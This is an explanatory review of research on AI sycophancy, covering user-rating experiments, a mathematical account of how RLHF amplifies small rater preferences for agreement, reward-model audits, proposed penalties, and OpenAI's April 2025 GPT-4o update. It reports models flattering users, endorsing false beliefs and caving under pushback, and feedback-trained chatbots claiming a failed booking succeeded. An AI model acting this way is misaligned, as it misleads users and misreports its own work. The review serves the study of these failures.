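Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, tested whether people rate an AI more highly the more it agrees with them. They used four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. The default version had no special instructions. The objective version had instructions to judge claims on their merits, disagree when appropriate, and stay respectful. The softly sycophantic version was supportive and disagreed very gently, and the strongly sycophantic version put agreement ahead of accuracy.

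The researchers first gave each version some standard tests. In one, a simulated user repeatedly pushed for a wrong answer to a factual question. Then 200 people each discussed three policy proposals with one version of the AI and rated it on five-point scales. The proposals were stronger moderation of social media, a four-day working week and a ban on single-use plastics. The ratings in the table are each version's advantage over the objective one, after statistical adjustment.

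| Version | Validated users in advice tests | Correct answers after pressure | Respect | Satisfaction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Objective | 50.1% | 81.9% | – | – |
| Default | 78.4% | 59.6% | +0.78 | +0.64 |
| Softly sycophantic | 94.3% | 44.7% | +0.71 | +0.47 |
| Strongly sycophantic | 94.3% | 8.7% | +0.81 | +0.52 |

People found the objective version less respectful and less satisfying than all the others, and trusted it less than the default. But the strongly sycophantic version, which gave in to pressure on almost everything, was rated no higher than the default. With about 50 people per version, the study could have missed an advantage of 0.2 or 0.3 points. The default's average satisfaction was also already 4.41 out of 5, which left little room for improvement.

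The objective version was better at sticking to correct answers under pressure, but it was no more accurate than the others without pressure, when all four versions scored between 53% and 54% on a general knowledge test. The people in the study discussed policies that reasonable people disagree about, so they didn't see how often each version gave in on factual questions. The ratings therefore show that the most reliable version was the least popular, but not that anyone knowingly preferred a wrong answer.

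Naveed and Fain also acknowledge that they didn't vary tone and agreement separately. The largest gap was in respect, as one would expect if the objective version was a bit brusque. Cheng and colleagues' experiment suggests that people approve of an AI somewhat less when it disagrees, whatever its tone, but how much of this gap was due to tone is unknown.

The other experiment tested whether the popular versions were more useful. 198 people wrote two emails, one complaining about receiving the wrong headphones and one about noisy neighbours, and got feedback from one of the four versions. People who used the objective version added about 15 words to their drafts on average, compared with 7 for the softly sycophantic one. Scored by an AI grader from 0 to 5, the drafts improved by between 0.24 and 0.34 points, and their final quality did not differ significantly between versions. Writing a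 complaint about headphones may be too easy for frank feedback to make much difference.

The tests also checked for flattery of the author. A judge model compared feedback on the same poem, argument or mathematical solution with and without the remark that the user had written it. Excluding ties, the remark made the default version's feedback more positive 79.5% of the time. It also made the objective version's feedback more positive in 64.4% of cases, so that version may not have been fully objective.

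Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, also found that people don't want more sycophancy than they already get. The 1,500 participants made decisions in 30 settings, some moral and some with objectively correct answers. The AI flattered them and offered more considerations in favour of what they were already inclined to do. On average, its advice still moved them away from their initial leanings, because the information in it outweighed the flattery. Making the AI more sycophantic weakened this effect.

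This seems to conflict with the experiments on personal advice, but the comparisons were different. Cheng and colleagues compared approval with condemnation, and Ibrahim and colleagues compared approval with neutrality and challenge. Schwardmann's ordinary AI was about as sycophantic as other leading models, like Naveed and Fain's default version. Perhaps people dislike an AI that is noticeably less supportive than they are used to, but don't care about extra support. If so, ratings would discourage developers from making chatbots franker more than they would encourage extreme flattery.

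The topic could also matter, because people may want support when they ask about a quarrel but information when they ask about an economic decision. In the audit of Chatbot Arena, too, the preference for agreement was strongest among people who were wrong about morals or relationships.

### When the other chatbot seems biased

Political conversations can show how people judge an AI that disagrees with them. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 3,285 people, using four political topics and four language models. According to Tech Policy Press' *What Research Says About AI Sycophancy*, the topics included gun rights and abortion, and people stated their views on gun control, and how certain they were, before the conversation.

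People consistently preferred chatbots that agreed with them to chatbots that challenged them. Their opinions became more extreme and more certain after talking with the agreeable chatbots, and less so after talking with the disagreeable ones. They also considered the agreeable chatbots unbiased and the disagreeable ones highly biased.

People can judge the disagreeable chatbot biased without their pride being involved, even though finding fault with a source that contradicts them looks like feedback rejection. Someone convinced of a view has reason to think that an AI arguing against it is slanted, and a chatbot that always argues for the other side is in fact biased. People's failure to see the same bias in a chatbot that always argued for their side is a more telling error.

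Rathje and colleagues also tried to separate the effects of one-sided facts and validation. One-sided facts made people's attitudes more extreme and certain, whereas validation made the conversation more enjoyable. This resembles the division between feelings and judgments in the older psychology research. The results also mean that a chatbot could present balanced facts and still win votes through validation, or mislead people with one-sided facts and no compliments. If a developer removed only the compliments, people would enjoy the chatbot somewhat less, but its one-sided facts would still distort their views.

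### What the studies measured about the self

These experiments show that people often rate an AI more highly for taking their side. They provide much less evidence about whether people do so to think well of themselves, because the researchers mostly treated how people see themselves as something the AI might change, not as a possible cause of the ratings.

Rathje and colleagues found that agreeable chatbots increased people's belief that they were better than average on traits such as intelligence and empathy. In a three-week study, Ibrahim and colleagues found no reliable change in how people compared themselves with the average person (0.06 standard deviations), and only a weak tendency to rate themselves above the people in their own lives (0.11, p = 0.08). A brief conversation about politics with a chatbot can apparently raise people's opinion of themselves, even when they aren't discussing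 themselves, but the effect may not last or accumulate.

Cheng and colleagues recorded participants' personality traits, demographics and attitudes to AI. None of these changed how much the AI's approval improved participants' ratings of it. That result would be consistent with a motive that nearly everyone shares, but self-esteem was not among the traits recorded. The researchers did measure people's belief that they were in the right, which is a kind of self-view, but only after the AI had influenced it.

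None of these experiments tests the motive directly. To do that, researchers would need to include people who think badly of themselves in the relevant respect, and to define carefully what counts as taking the user's side. Suppose the person who wrote the lunch plan says, "I think I've made a mess of this." Ibrahim and colleagues define sycophancy as affirming the user's views, so a chatbot that fits their definition should agree that the plan is a mess. Cheng and colleagues' definition includes affirming the user's self-image, which would mean reassuring the person that they did well.

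Both definitions lead to the same praise for users who already think well of their plans, but for the self-critical author, one leads to an answer that confirms the low opinion and the other to an answer that flatters. Researchers could show both answers, along with a neutral one that was equally easy to read, to people who had already stated their opinion of themselves. If self-critical people chose the flattering answer, self-enhancement would be the better explanation, and if they chose the confirming answer, self-verification would be.

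## How a small bias in ratings becomes a flattering model

Votes for agreeable answers change a chatbot in the same way whatever the raters' motive. Shapira and colleagues explain how raters who barely prefer agreement can produce a chatbot that agrees most of the time. Their analysis counts only agreement with a false belief.

### What the reward model learns

Let x be the user's message and y an answer to it. Let A(x, y) be 1 if the answer endorses the user's false belief and 0 if it corrects that belief, and let r(x, y) be the reward model's score for the answer.

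A reward model can learn whether agreement deserves a higher score than correction only from mixed pairs, in which one answer agrees and the other corrects. The Bradley-Terry model uses only the gap between two scores, so adding 0.2 to the score of every agreeing answer would not change its predictions for two agreeing answers or for two corrections. Even a million comparisons between agreeing answers would not show how agreement compares with correction.

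For a mixed pair, let P be the probability that a rater chooses the agreeing answer. The log-odds, ln(P / (1 − P)), are zero if raters are evenly split, positive if they lean toward agreement and negative if they lean toward correction. Shapira and colleagues measure the raters' bias on message x as

B(x) = the average of ln(P / (1 − P)) over mixed pairs

The average covers the answers that the base model, the chatbot before this stage of training, would give, in the proportions in which it would give them. If the Bradley-Terry model describes the raters correctly, the log-odds for each pair equal the difference between the two answers' scores. Averaging over all the mixed pairs then gives

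Δ(x) = B(x)

where Δ(x), the reward gap, is the average score of the agreeing answers minus the average score of the corrections.

Suppose that for every mixed pair about the lunch plan, raters choose the agreeing answer 55% of the time. The reward gap is then ln(0.55 / 0.45), or 0.20. Someone who read a few dozen of these votes would probably not notice any bias.

### How training multiplies the gap

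The next stage of training looks for the chatbot that maximises

average reward − (1/β) × KL

KL stands for Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the chatbot's answers have drifted from those of the base model. β is the strength of the optimisation, and a larger β reduces the penalty for drifting. If training finds the best trade-off, each answer's new probability is its old probability multiplied by e^(βr), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1.

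Let p be the share of answers that agree with the false belief before training and q the share afterwards. If all the agreeing answers have one score and all the corrections have another, then

q / (1 − q) = p / (1 − p) × e^(βΔ)

With a reward gap of 0.20, this gives the following shares:

| Optimisation strength (β) | Base model agrees 30% of the time | Base model agrees 1% of the time |
| --- | --- | --- |
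| 1 | 34.4% | 1.2% |
| 5 | 53.9% | 2.7% |
| 10 | 76.1% | 7.0% |

The raters preferred agreement by only 55 to 45, but at a strength of 10 the chatbot agrees with the false belief about three-quarters of the time. These strengths are illustrative, not estimates for any commercial chatbot.

The last column shows that the effect also depends on the base model. Shapira and colleagues find that the change in agreement is proportional to p(1 − p), which is close to zero when the base model nearly always gives the same kind of answer. For example, a chatbot that almost never endorses bad arithmetic produces few endorsements that training could reward.

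Training magnifies a preference for correction in the same way. If raters chose the agreeing answer in 45% of mixed pairs instead of 55%, training at a strength of 10 would cut agreement from 30% to about 5%. So the raters' preference determines whether optimisation increases or reduces flattery.

Developers can also use a reward model without further training, through best-of-N selection: the chatbot writes N answers, and the user sees the one with the highest score. This multiplies an answer's probability by N × U^(N−1), where U is the share of the base model's answers that score no higher. With N = 4, an answer at the 50th percentile becomes half as likely, while one at the 90th becomes almost three times as likely. Users therefore see agreeing answers more often if those answers are over-represented among the top scorers.

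### When the averages mislead

An auditor would naturally measure the percentage of mixed pairs that agreement wins, but this can point in the opposite direction from the reward gap. Suppose the base model has ten equally likely ways of agreeing with the lunch plan. Nine are mildly encouraging, and each beats the correction 60% of the time. The tenth tells the user to mortgage their house to fund the plan, and it wins only 1% of the time.

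Agreement wins 54.1% of these comparisons on average. But each 60% win rate contributes log-odds of about +0.41, while the 1% win rate contributes about −4.60, so the average log-odds are about −0.09. The reward model therefore gives agreement a slightly lower average score than correction, even though raters usually chose agreement.

Shapira and colleagues show that the sign of the reward gap predicts the direction of the change only when optimisation is weak. For stronger optimisation, m₁/m₀ replaces the factor e^(βΔ) in the formula for q. Here m₁ is the average of e^(βr) over the agreeing answers, and m₀ is the same average over the corrections. Agreement increases whenever m₁ is larger than m₀.

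For the ten answers, m₁/m₀ is about 1.35 at a strength of 1, so agreement rises from 30% to about 37% even though the reward gap is negative. Training almost eliminates the advice to mortgage the house and makes the nine encouraging answers more common. Agreement falls, as the negative gap would suggest, only at strengths below about 0.1. An auditor would therefore need to know the spread of the scores as well as their average.

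Rare answers can also reverse the result in the other direction. Suppose every agreeing answer scores 1, while 99% of corrections score 0 and the other 1% score 3. Starting from 30%, agreement rises to about 49% at a strength of 1 but falls to 0.2% at a strength of 5, because strong optimisation concentrates on the few excellent corrections, though a real training run might never sample them.

A third problem arises if the Bradley-Terry model doesn't fit the raters. It requires log-odds to add up, so that if A beats B by 0.4 and B beats C by 0.3, A must beat C by 0.7. People's choices need not be so orderly. Shapira and colleagues construct an example with four answers in which B(x) is +0.32, yet the best-fitting reward model has a gap of −0.07. They also prove a limit on how much harm a poor fit can do:

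Δ(x) ≥ B(x) − ε / (δ(1 − δ))

Here ε is the average error in the reward model's predicted probabilities for mixed pairs, and δ is chosen so that all the actual and predicted probabilities lie between δ and 1 − δ. If they all lie between 10% and 90%, a bias of 0.20 guarantees a positive gap only when the average error is below 1.8 percentage points. The gap may still be positive with larger errors.

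The derivation also assumes unlimited preference data, a reward model that can represent any pattern of scores, and training that reaches the exact optimum. Real reward models have to generalise from a limited number of comparisons. This could make the bias worse, since a model trained on many subjects where raters preferred agreement may learn to reward agreement on subjects where they had no such preference.

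### Measurements on reward models

Shapira and colleagues tested how often publicly available reward models favour false beliefs. They added a user's opinion ("I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure") to trivia questions or had the user challenge the chatbot's first answer. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers with instructions to support the user and 64 with instructions to be accurate. They scored all 128 with three reward models trained on human comparisons.

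On roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts, answers that agreed with the user had a higher average score than corrections. The share was similar for all three reward models and slightly higher when the user challenged the chatbot. The scores favoured correction on most prompts, so these models had not learned a simple rule that users are always right.

The estimate has two weaknesses. The instructions to support the user may have made those answers more encouraging or confident as well as more agreeable, and the researchers did not control for tone or length. Some of the prompts also contained no false belief. In one, the user asks for the chatbot's favourite colour and suggests blue, and in another type, the user tentatively suggests the correct answer. A reward model should score agreement highly in these cases, so including them could inflate the estimate.

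The researchers then separated the prompts by the sign of the reward gap and applied best-of-N selection to answers from a different chatbot. As N grew, that chatbot became more sycophantic on prompts where agreement earned a higher reward and less so on the others, as the theory predicts. Some connection was almost inevitable, because the researchers used the same reward model to sort the prompts and select the answers. Still, the result shows that a gap measured on artificially agreeable answers predicts whether selection will make a chatbot's ordinary answers more or less sycophantic.

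They also compared an openly available chatbot before and after RLHF and found more sycophancy afterwards. This is weaker evidence for the mechanism because they had not trained the chatbot themselves, and its reward model may have had different biases from the three they measured.

Newer reward models have the same problem. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five on questions that each could answer correctly when the user expressed no opinion. When the user suggested a wrong answer, they favoured it in 24% to 63% of cases. The model at the top of a leading benchmark did so in 31%. Lack of knowledge can't explain these errors, since the models could identify the right answer without the suggestion.

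These tests used factual questions in which nobody had much pride at stake. They show that reward models can learn a preference for agreement, but not that raters' wish to think well of themselves caused it.

Biased ratings do not account for all sycophancy. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) used multiple-choice questions to test 13 versions of openly available models, from base models, which have had no chatbot training, to final releases. Every base model gave some weight to a user's claim in the prompt, and more to a professor's claim than to that of a stranger who was usually wrong. Human ratings cannot have caused this, because the base models had not been trained on them.

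The tendency to give in to objections developed differently. When a user replied, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", the base models mostly kept their correct answers. The released chatbots abandoned more than half of the answers they had held least firmly. This behaviour was already present after supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. Later training on preferences reduced it in the Tülu 3 family of models and increased it in the OLMo 2 family. Both results are compatible with Shapira and colleagues' theory, which predicts a change in either direction depending on the preference data.

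### Subtracting a penalty for agreement

If a developer knows that the reward favours agreement with false beliefs, the obvious remedy is to subtract a penalty from it. Shapira and colleagues calculate how large the penalty should be. They look for the chatbot that is closest, in KL divergence, to the one ordinary training would produce, but that agrees with a false belief no more often than the base model did.

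The solution is to replace r(x, y) with

r(x, y) − λA(x, y)

on messages that contain a false belief, and to leave the reward alone on all others. The penalty λ multiplies the odds of agreement by e^(−βλ). Ordinary training multiplies them by m₁/m₀, so the two effects cancel when

λ = (1/β) × ln(m₁/m₀)

If this number is negative, training already reduces agreement and the penalty is zero. In the lunch-plan example with a 55% win rate, m₁/m₀ is e^(0.20β), so λ is 0.20 at every strength and the penalty exactly cancels the advantage that raters gave to agreement.

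The chatbot then still agrees with the bad plan 30% of the time, as it did before training. A larger penalty would lower that rate but would also move the chatbot further from the one the raters' other preferences would have produced. Calculating λ separately for every message would be impractical, so Shapira and colleagues also derive a single penalty that holds agreement steady on average. They haven't tested whether either version preserves the other benefits of training.

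To apply the penalty, a developer has to detect whether the user's belief is false and whether the answer endorses it. Mistaking a true belief for a false one would penalise warranted agreement. If the lunch business would make $2 on every meal, the chatbot could lose reward for saying so. Training will also push the chatbot toward any kind of endorsement the detector misses. A chatbot that loses reward for calling the plan profitable might instead praise the market research and never mention the costs. Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that neutrality is hard to distinguish from soft endorsement and that training against an imperfect detector may exploit its errors.

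Papadatos and Freedman (2024), in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, had already tried something similar. They trained a probe, a small classifier, to score sycophancy from a reward model's internal activity, and subtracted a multiple of that score from the reward. Then they had a chatbot comment on 300 poems that the user claimed to like or dislike, and chose the answer with the highest reward from up to 32. Choosing from more answers made the comments depend more on the user's opinion under the ordinary reward, but less under the corrected one.

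That result is encouraging, but there is no correct opinion of a poem, so the experiment could not show whether the penalty also suppressed agreement with users who were right. Fein and colleagues checked this on factual questions. They tried to remove the part of a reward model's internal activity associated with agreeing with the user, but could not reduce agreement with wrong answers without reducing agreement with right ones or causing other problems. The same method worked well for simpler biases, such as a preference for answers of a certain length. More complicated detectors might do better, but there does not seem to be a simple correction for sycophancy yet.

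### Why more raters do not help

Hiring more raters does not make the ratings less biased. Going from 100 votes on a mixed pair to 10,000 cuts the margin of error around a 55% preference from about 10 points to about one, but the reward gap is still 0.20.

Some ways of combining votes make the gap larger. Suppose a developer asks 11 raters about each pair and records only the majority's choice. If each rater independently has a 55% chance of choosing agreement, the majority will choose it 63% of the time. A reward model fitted to these majority choices would have a gap of 0.55, nearly three times as large. At a strength of 5, agreement would rise from 30% to 87% rather than to 54%. The gap grows because majority votes discard the disagreement between raters, which here was the only sign that the preference was weak.

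Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, separates three kinds of lasting bias in a panel of judges: one that all judges have, one that only members of the same panel share, and one peculiar to each judge. Averaging removes only the last. If the correlation between the biases of k judges on a panel is ρ, leaving aside the bias that everyone has, then averaging reduces bias as much as it would with

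k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent judges. Twelve judges with similar training and a correlation of 0.9 are worth about 1.1 independent ones. Their random errors still average out, to about 29% of a single judge's, so their verdicts look much more reliable than they are.

*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* applies the same reasoning to annotators. It hypothesizes that stressful working conditions may lead them to prefer answers that offer immediate, unconditional emotional support. If 20% of ratings come from people in this state, and it makes them 15 percentage points more likely to choose such an answer, an even split becomes 53 to 47 in its favor. That produces a reward gap of about 0.12, enough to raise the share of such answers from 30% to 59% at a strength of 10.

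Stress might also affect many annotators at the same company at once. With 1,000 annotators in groups of 200 and a correlation of 0.1 within each group, the ratings would be as informative as those of about 48 independent people. The correlation would make the three-point shift harder to detect but wouldn't change its size. Nobody has measured this correlation among RLHF annotators, and there is no direct evidence that stress has altered their preferences.

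Bias from raters' wish to think well of themselves would be harder to dilute with new raters than bias from stress. A developer could reduce any bias specific to one workplace by hiring annotators from several companies with different working conditions. But most people view themselves favourably, so a new group of users rating praise of their own plans would probably have the same bias as the last one.

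### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Users' reactions can also enter training directly. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), chatbots trained on user feedback learned to agree strongly with users' political opinions. When a booking tool failed, some learned to say the booking had succeeded, which could earn good feedback in the short term.

The best-known case involves ChatGPT, which about 500 million people were using each week in April 2025. On 24 and 25 April, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind the chatbot, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had recognised a problem and changed the model's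 standing instructions to limit the damage. The next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

Within days, OpenAI explained in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and that the model's answers had become "overly supportive but disingenuous". In a second statement, on 2 May, it said the update had combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believed that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

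A thumbs-up or thumbs-down rates a single answer, so the derivation from mixed pairs doesn't apply directly. But the formula for training works with any reward, and it shows how adding a signal could have this effect. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the main signal favours correction by 0.30 and the thumbs favour agreement by 0.50. If the main signal has 90% of the weight, the combined gap is 0.9 × (−0.30) + 0.1 × 0.50 = −0.22, and training reduces agreement. If that weight falls to 60%, the gap becomes +0.02 and training increases agreement, although neither signal has changed.

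Before OpenAI released the update, its automated evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone and style, but they did not specifically report sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed that risk for some time, but none of the tests it used to decide on a release measured it. The company released the update on the basis of the favourable results, despite the expert testers' impressions.

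The trial with users was not an independent check on the training, because it also relied on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. If training on those ratings had made the model try to please users, the same kind of ratings would also have made the result look like an improvement. Arbuzov describes the general problem that a judge who takes part in two stages of a decision brings the same bias to both. The expert testers judged the model by a different standard, which may be why some of them noticed that something was wrong.

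The cause of the shift is less clear. OpenAI called its account an "early assessment" and said only that each change "may have played a part". It thought user feedback had "likely" amplified the shift, and it had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect. Neither statement includes an experiment that removed the changes one at a time, or a figure for how much the thumbs ratings favoured agreement. The case is therefore good evidence that a model can become more sycophantic and still pass a test of user approval, but weaker evidence that the thumbs ratings caused the sycophancy.

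It is even weaker evidence about pride. The users who gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down were mostly judging replies to their own messages, but they could have approved of an agreeable answer because they held the same mistaken belief or found the answer kind. Much of the behavior OpenAI described, such as encouraging anger, can occur without anyone feeling flattered.

OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before future releases and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch even when user trials went well. It also said it would change how it collects feedback, to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction". A thumbs-up or thumbs-down given right after reading an answer can't measure that, because the user doesn't yet know whether the advice was good.

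## Ratings by people who are not being flattered

A developer could ask outsiders to judge replies instead of relying on ratings from the users who received them. Psychologists have compared targets of flattery with bystanders at least since *Evaluation of an ingratiator by target persons and bystanders* (Jones, Stires and colleagues, 1968). Flattery usually sways bystanders less, but they have biases of their own.

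### Targets and bystanders

*Impact of Ingratiation on Judgments and Evaluations* (Gordon, 1996) combined studies of ingratiation, which includes flattery, agreement and other ways of getting people to like you. Ingratiation slightly improved how people rated the ingratiator's performance and had a significantly stronger effect on how much they liked the ingratiator. Both effects depended on several factors, including how transparent the attempt was and whether the person judging was its target or an observer.

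Rogers, Sezer and Klein, in *Too Naïve to Lead*, draw on a 2002 paper by Vonk to explain why targets and observers react differently to flattery. Targets want to believe the praise, and it usually fits the favourable view they already have of themselves, so they seldom ask why somebody said it. Observers don't get the pleasure of being praised and are quicker to suspect that the flatterer wants something. In Rogers and colleagues' own studies, which had 4,612 participants in total, observers often concluded that leaders who did favours for flatterers had naively fallen for the flattery, and thought those leaders less competent.

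Outsiders may be less suspicious of flattery when it comes from a chatbot. An employee who praises the boss might want a promotion. A chatbot has no career, so outsiders would have to suspect that the company behind it wants users to come back.

Peck and Levashina (2017), in *Impression Management and Interview and Job Performance Ratings*, combined the results of 18 articles on how job candidates and employees try to make a good impression. In the interviews, some ratings came from the interviewer whom the candidate was trying to impress, and others came from an observer. The table shows the correlations between candidates' tactics and the ratings they received, adjusted for measurement error, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

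| Candidate's tactics | Interviewer's rating | Observer's rating |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Aimed at the interviewer, such as compliments and agreement | 0.21 (0.09 to 0.33) | 0.09 (0.04 to 0.13) |
| Aimed at the candidate's own image, such as self-promotion | 0.30 (0.21 to 0.40) | 0.13 (−0.19 to 0.46) |
| All tactics | 0.27 (0.19 to 0.35) | 0.11 (−0.06 to 0.29) |

The first row is the closest to flattery. If half the candidates flatter, correlations of 0.21 and 0.09 mean that a randomly chosen flatterer would get a better rating than a randomly chosen non-flatterer about 62% of the time from the interviewer and 55% of the time from an observer. If raters of chatbots behaved the same way, using observers would greatly reduce the problem but not remove it. Training at a strength of 5 would raise agreement with a false belief from 30% to 83% using the targets' ratings and to 54% using the observers'.

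However, the difference between interviewers and observers is uncertain. A rough test based on the confidence intervals gives a p-value of about 0.07 for the first row and 0.10 for all tactics together. The two kinds of rating also come mostly from different studies, which may have differed in other ways.

Something other than pride may explain the difference. Self-promotion also seems to work better on interviewers than on observers, even though it doesn't praise the interviewer. Peck and Levashina suggest that interviewers are busier, because they have to ask questions, keep the conversation going and form a judgment at the same time. People comparing two written answers have no conversation to manage, whether or not they wrote the prompt. If workload explains much of the difference, switching to outside raters would help less than we would expect from the interview figures.

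Bystanders can also come to like a flatterer. In *Captatio Benevolentiae*, Cavazza and Guidetti had 63 Italian students read a speech by a fictitious candidate for a university board. In some versions, the candidate added that he had "always valued the students of this department", meaning either the reader's own department or the philosophy department. Students liked him best when he praised their own department and least when he praised nobody. When he praised the philosophers, their opinion of him fell in between and did not differ reliably from either.

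In a larger experiment with two more distant groups, students and farmers, the candidate's praise improved his ratings among both the people he praised and those who only observed. Observers seem to have concluded that someone who says kind things is kind. Outside raters could make the same inference about a chatbot that compliments a user, and rate its answer somewhat higher as a result.

### The author-coupling conjecture

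Shapira and colleagues conjecture that author-coupled ratings, in which people judge answers to their own prompts, produce more sycophantic models than independent ratings do. They expect this because of self-agreement, meaning that nearly everyone who writes a mistaken prompt believes the mistake, while only some independent raters do.

The benefit of using independent raters should therefore depend on how common the mistake is. Let s be the share of raters who hold the user's false belief. Let a be the probability that a rater who holds it chooses the agreeing answer, and c the probability that a rater who doesn't hold it does so. Then, in a mixed pair,

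P(agreement wins) = s × a + (1 − s) × c

Suppose agreement wins 65% of votes from raters who hold the mistaken belief (a) and 40% from raters who don't (c). Authors all hold the belief, so agreement wins 65% of their votes. If 20% of independent raters hold it too, agreement wins only 45% of theirs, and training on those votes would make the chatbot less sycophantic. If 80% of them hold it, agreement wins 60%, which is not much better than asking the authors. With these numbers, independent raters favour correction only when fewer than 40% of them share the mistake, so they would be most useful for unusual errors and least useful for popular myths.

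Pride would make authors even more likely to choose responses that agree with them, without affecting the independent raters. It could also matter when only the author has an opinion beforehand. No outsider believes in the lunch plan before reading it, so an outsider would make the author's mistake only by overlooking the costs too. That could easily happen if the rater has dozens of other comparisons to finish.

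Shapira and colleagues' experiments do not test the conjecture, because they used existing reward models and did not vary who did the rating. Comparing HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena with Community Alignment does not test it either, because the datasets differ in their claims, users, answers and instructions as well as in who wrote the prompts.

The two datasets whose raters wrote the prompts differ in when the preference for agreeable answers is strongest. Bhattacharjee and colleagues report that as the stakes of the conversation go from low to high, the margin for the more agreeable answer rises from 7.8 to 16.3 points in Chatbot Arena but falls from 12.5 to 2.9 points in HH-RLHF. Knowing that raters wrote the prompts is therefore not enough to predict what they will reward. Perhaps the datasets differ because Arena visitors bring real high-stakes problems, while the paid workers behind HH-RLHF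 invent theirs.

A direct test would have different people rate the same pairs of answers. Researchers could collect prompts from people with real plans or opinions and generate two answers to each, one that agrees with the author and one that corrects them. They would then show both answers to the author and to strangers whose own beliefs they had already asked about. If strangers who share the author's belief choose agreement more often than those who don't, raters are favoring answers that match their own beliefs. If authors choose it more often still, the difference could come from pride or from something only the author knows.

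To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 59% to 55% in the share of votes for agreement, researchers would need about 2,400 mixed pairs for each group of raters, or somewhat fewer if the groups rated identical pairs. They could then train one reward model on each group's votes to see whether the difference also appears in the models' scores, which is what the conjecture is about.

### Imagining oneself as the user

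Some developers ask outside raters to put themselves in the user's place, as OpenAI did with its InstructGPT contractors in borderline cases. This helps the raters understand what the user wants, but it might also make them share some of the user's pride.

Dunning, Leuenberger and Sherman (1995) found in *A New Look at Motivated Inference* that just expecting to play a role can have this effect. They told 32 Cornell students that they would take part in a role play about therapy. Half expected to play the therapist and half to watch. While they waited, everyone read about "Beth", a successful therapist who was tall, the youngest child in her family and a leader in student activities. The students rated how much each characteristic had contributed to her success, then said which ones they shared.

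Students who expected to play the therapist rated the characteristics they shared with Beth as more important than those they lacked, by 0.47 standard deviations. Students who expected to watch showed no such bias and, if anything, rated the shared characteristics slightly lower (by 0.14). The researchers had assigned the roles at random, so the students who expected to play the therapist had no more real interest in the profession than the observers did.

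The students in this experiment expected to perform in front of other people and were defending characteristics they really had, whereas someone who imagines having written the lunch plan has no audience and no real plan to defend. Cheng and colleagues' experiments with imagined quarrels are closer to annotation, and people favoured approving replies there too.

Dunning and colleagues also found that pride can affect judgments of strangers without any role play. In another experiment, 20 students took a test that the researchers had made either easy or very hard, then rated descriptions of other people. Students who had failed rated a person who shared their own traits more favorably than one with traits they lacked, but students who had succeeded did not. By the same logic, an annotator who runs a small business and has just failed a quality check might rate someone else's business plan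 more generously.

These experiments were small, with p-values of about 0.04 for the role-play result and just under 0.05 for the failure result. Larger replications would be worthwhile, preferably using annotators, with some imagining they are the user and others judging as outsiders.

### Outsiders who want to be kind

An outsider with no pride at stake may still want to spare the user's feelings. Shen, Earl and Albarracin, in *Enhancing Others Through Information Selection*, studied this wish in seven experiments with 3,117 people in the United States. Participants thought they had an online partner who had just taken a new personality or intelligence test. After seeing a note from the partner about the result, they chose articles for the partner from a list of titles, half of which said the test was valid and half that it wasn't.

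Choosing "valid" for someone who did well, or "invalid" for someone who did badly, would help that person think well of themselves. In the first three experiments, the researchers varied how likeable the partner seemed. Likeable partners gave pleasant answers to some personal questions, dislikeable ones gave offensive answers, and neutral ones gave no information. The table shows the share of chosen articles that were flattering, calculated from the average numbers of articles.

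| Partner | Personality test, first experiment | Personality test, second experiment | Intelligence test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Likeable | 60% | 61% | 59% |
| Neutral | 56% | 59% | 55% |
| Dislikeable | 46% | 43% | 39% |

The neutral partner is probably the closest to an ordinary chatbot user, about whom an annotator knows little beyond the prompt. People favoured flattering articles even for this stranger, although they had nothing to gain from doing so and the stranger could not retaliate.

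Some of this kindness was reasonable. In both personality experiments, people mainly helped partners with good results trust those results, and on average did not help partners with bad results dismiss them. But in later experiments, where every partner had failed and was either likeable or dislikeable, people still chose mostly flattering articles for the likeable ones.

In the second and third experiments, people chose significantly more articles that would hurt dislikeable partners than articles that would please them. Outside raters might similarly prefer a harsh answer because they disliked the user's rudeness or political views. Their votes would then look less sycophantic without being more accurate.

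Another experiment tested whether people were flattering their partners or just agreeing with them. Some likeable partners took the less flattering view of their test result. One had failed but thought the test was valid, and another had done well but thought it was worthless. Both said they had never felt smart. People mostly contradicted these partners, choosing on average 2.60 flattering articles and 1.30 that supported the partner's own view.

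Third-party ratings could sometimes be worse than the user's own. Because of self-verification, a user who thinks poorly of their own lunch plan may find a frank answer more convincing, while a sympathetic stranger prefers the reassuring one.

Shen and colleagues also tested whether people would put accuracy first if asked. In the last experiment, 183 people had a likeable partner who had failed an intelligence test, and all read an expert's opinion that the test was good. The researchers told some to choose whatever they liked and others to choose as if they worked in human resources, where people need accurate information about their strengths and weaknesses. They told this second group that the choice was still theirs.

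| Instruction | Flattering articles | Unflattering articles |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Choose freely | 4.79 | 2.34 |
| Choose like human resources staff | 3.63 | 3.51 |

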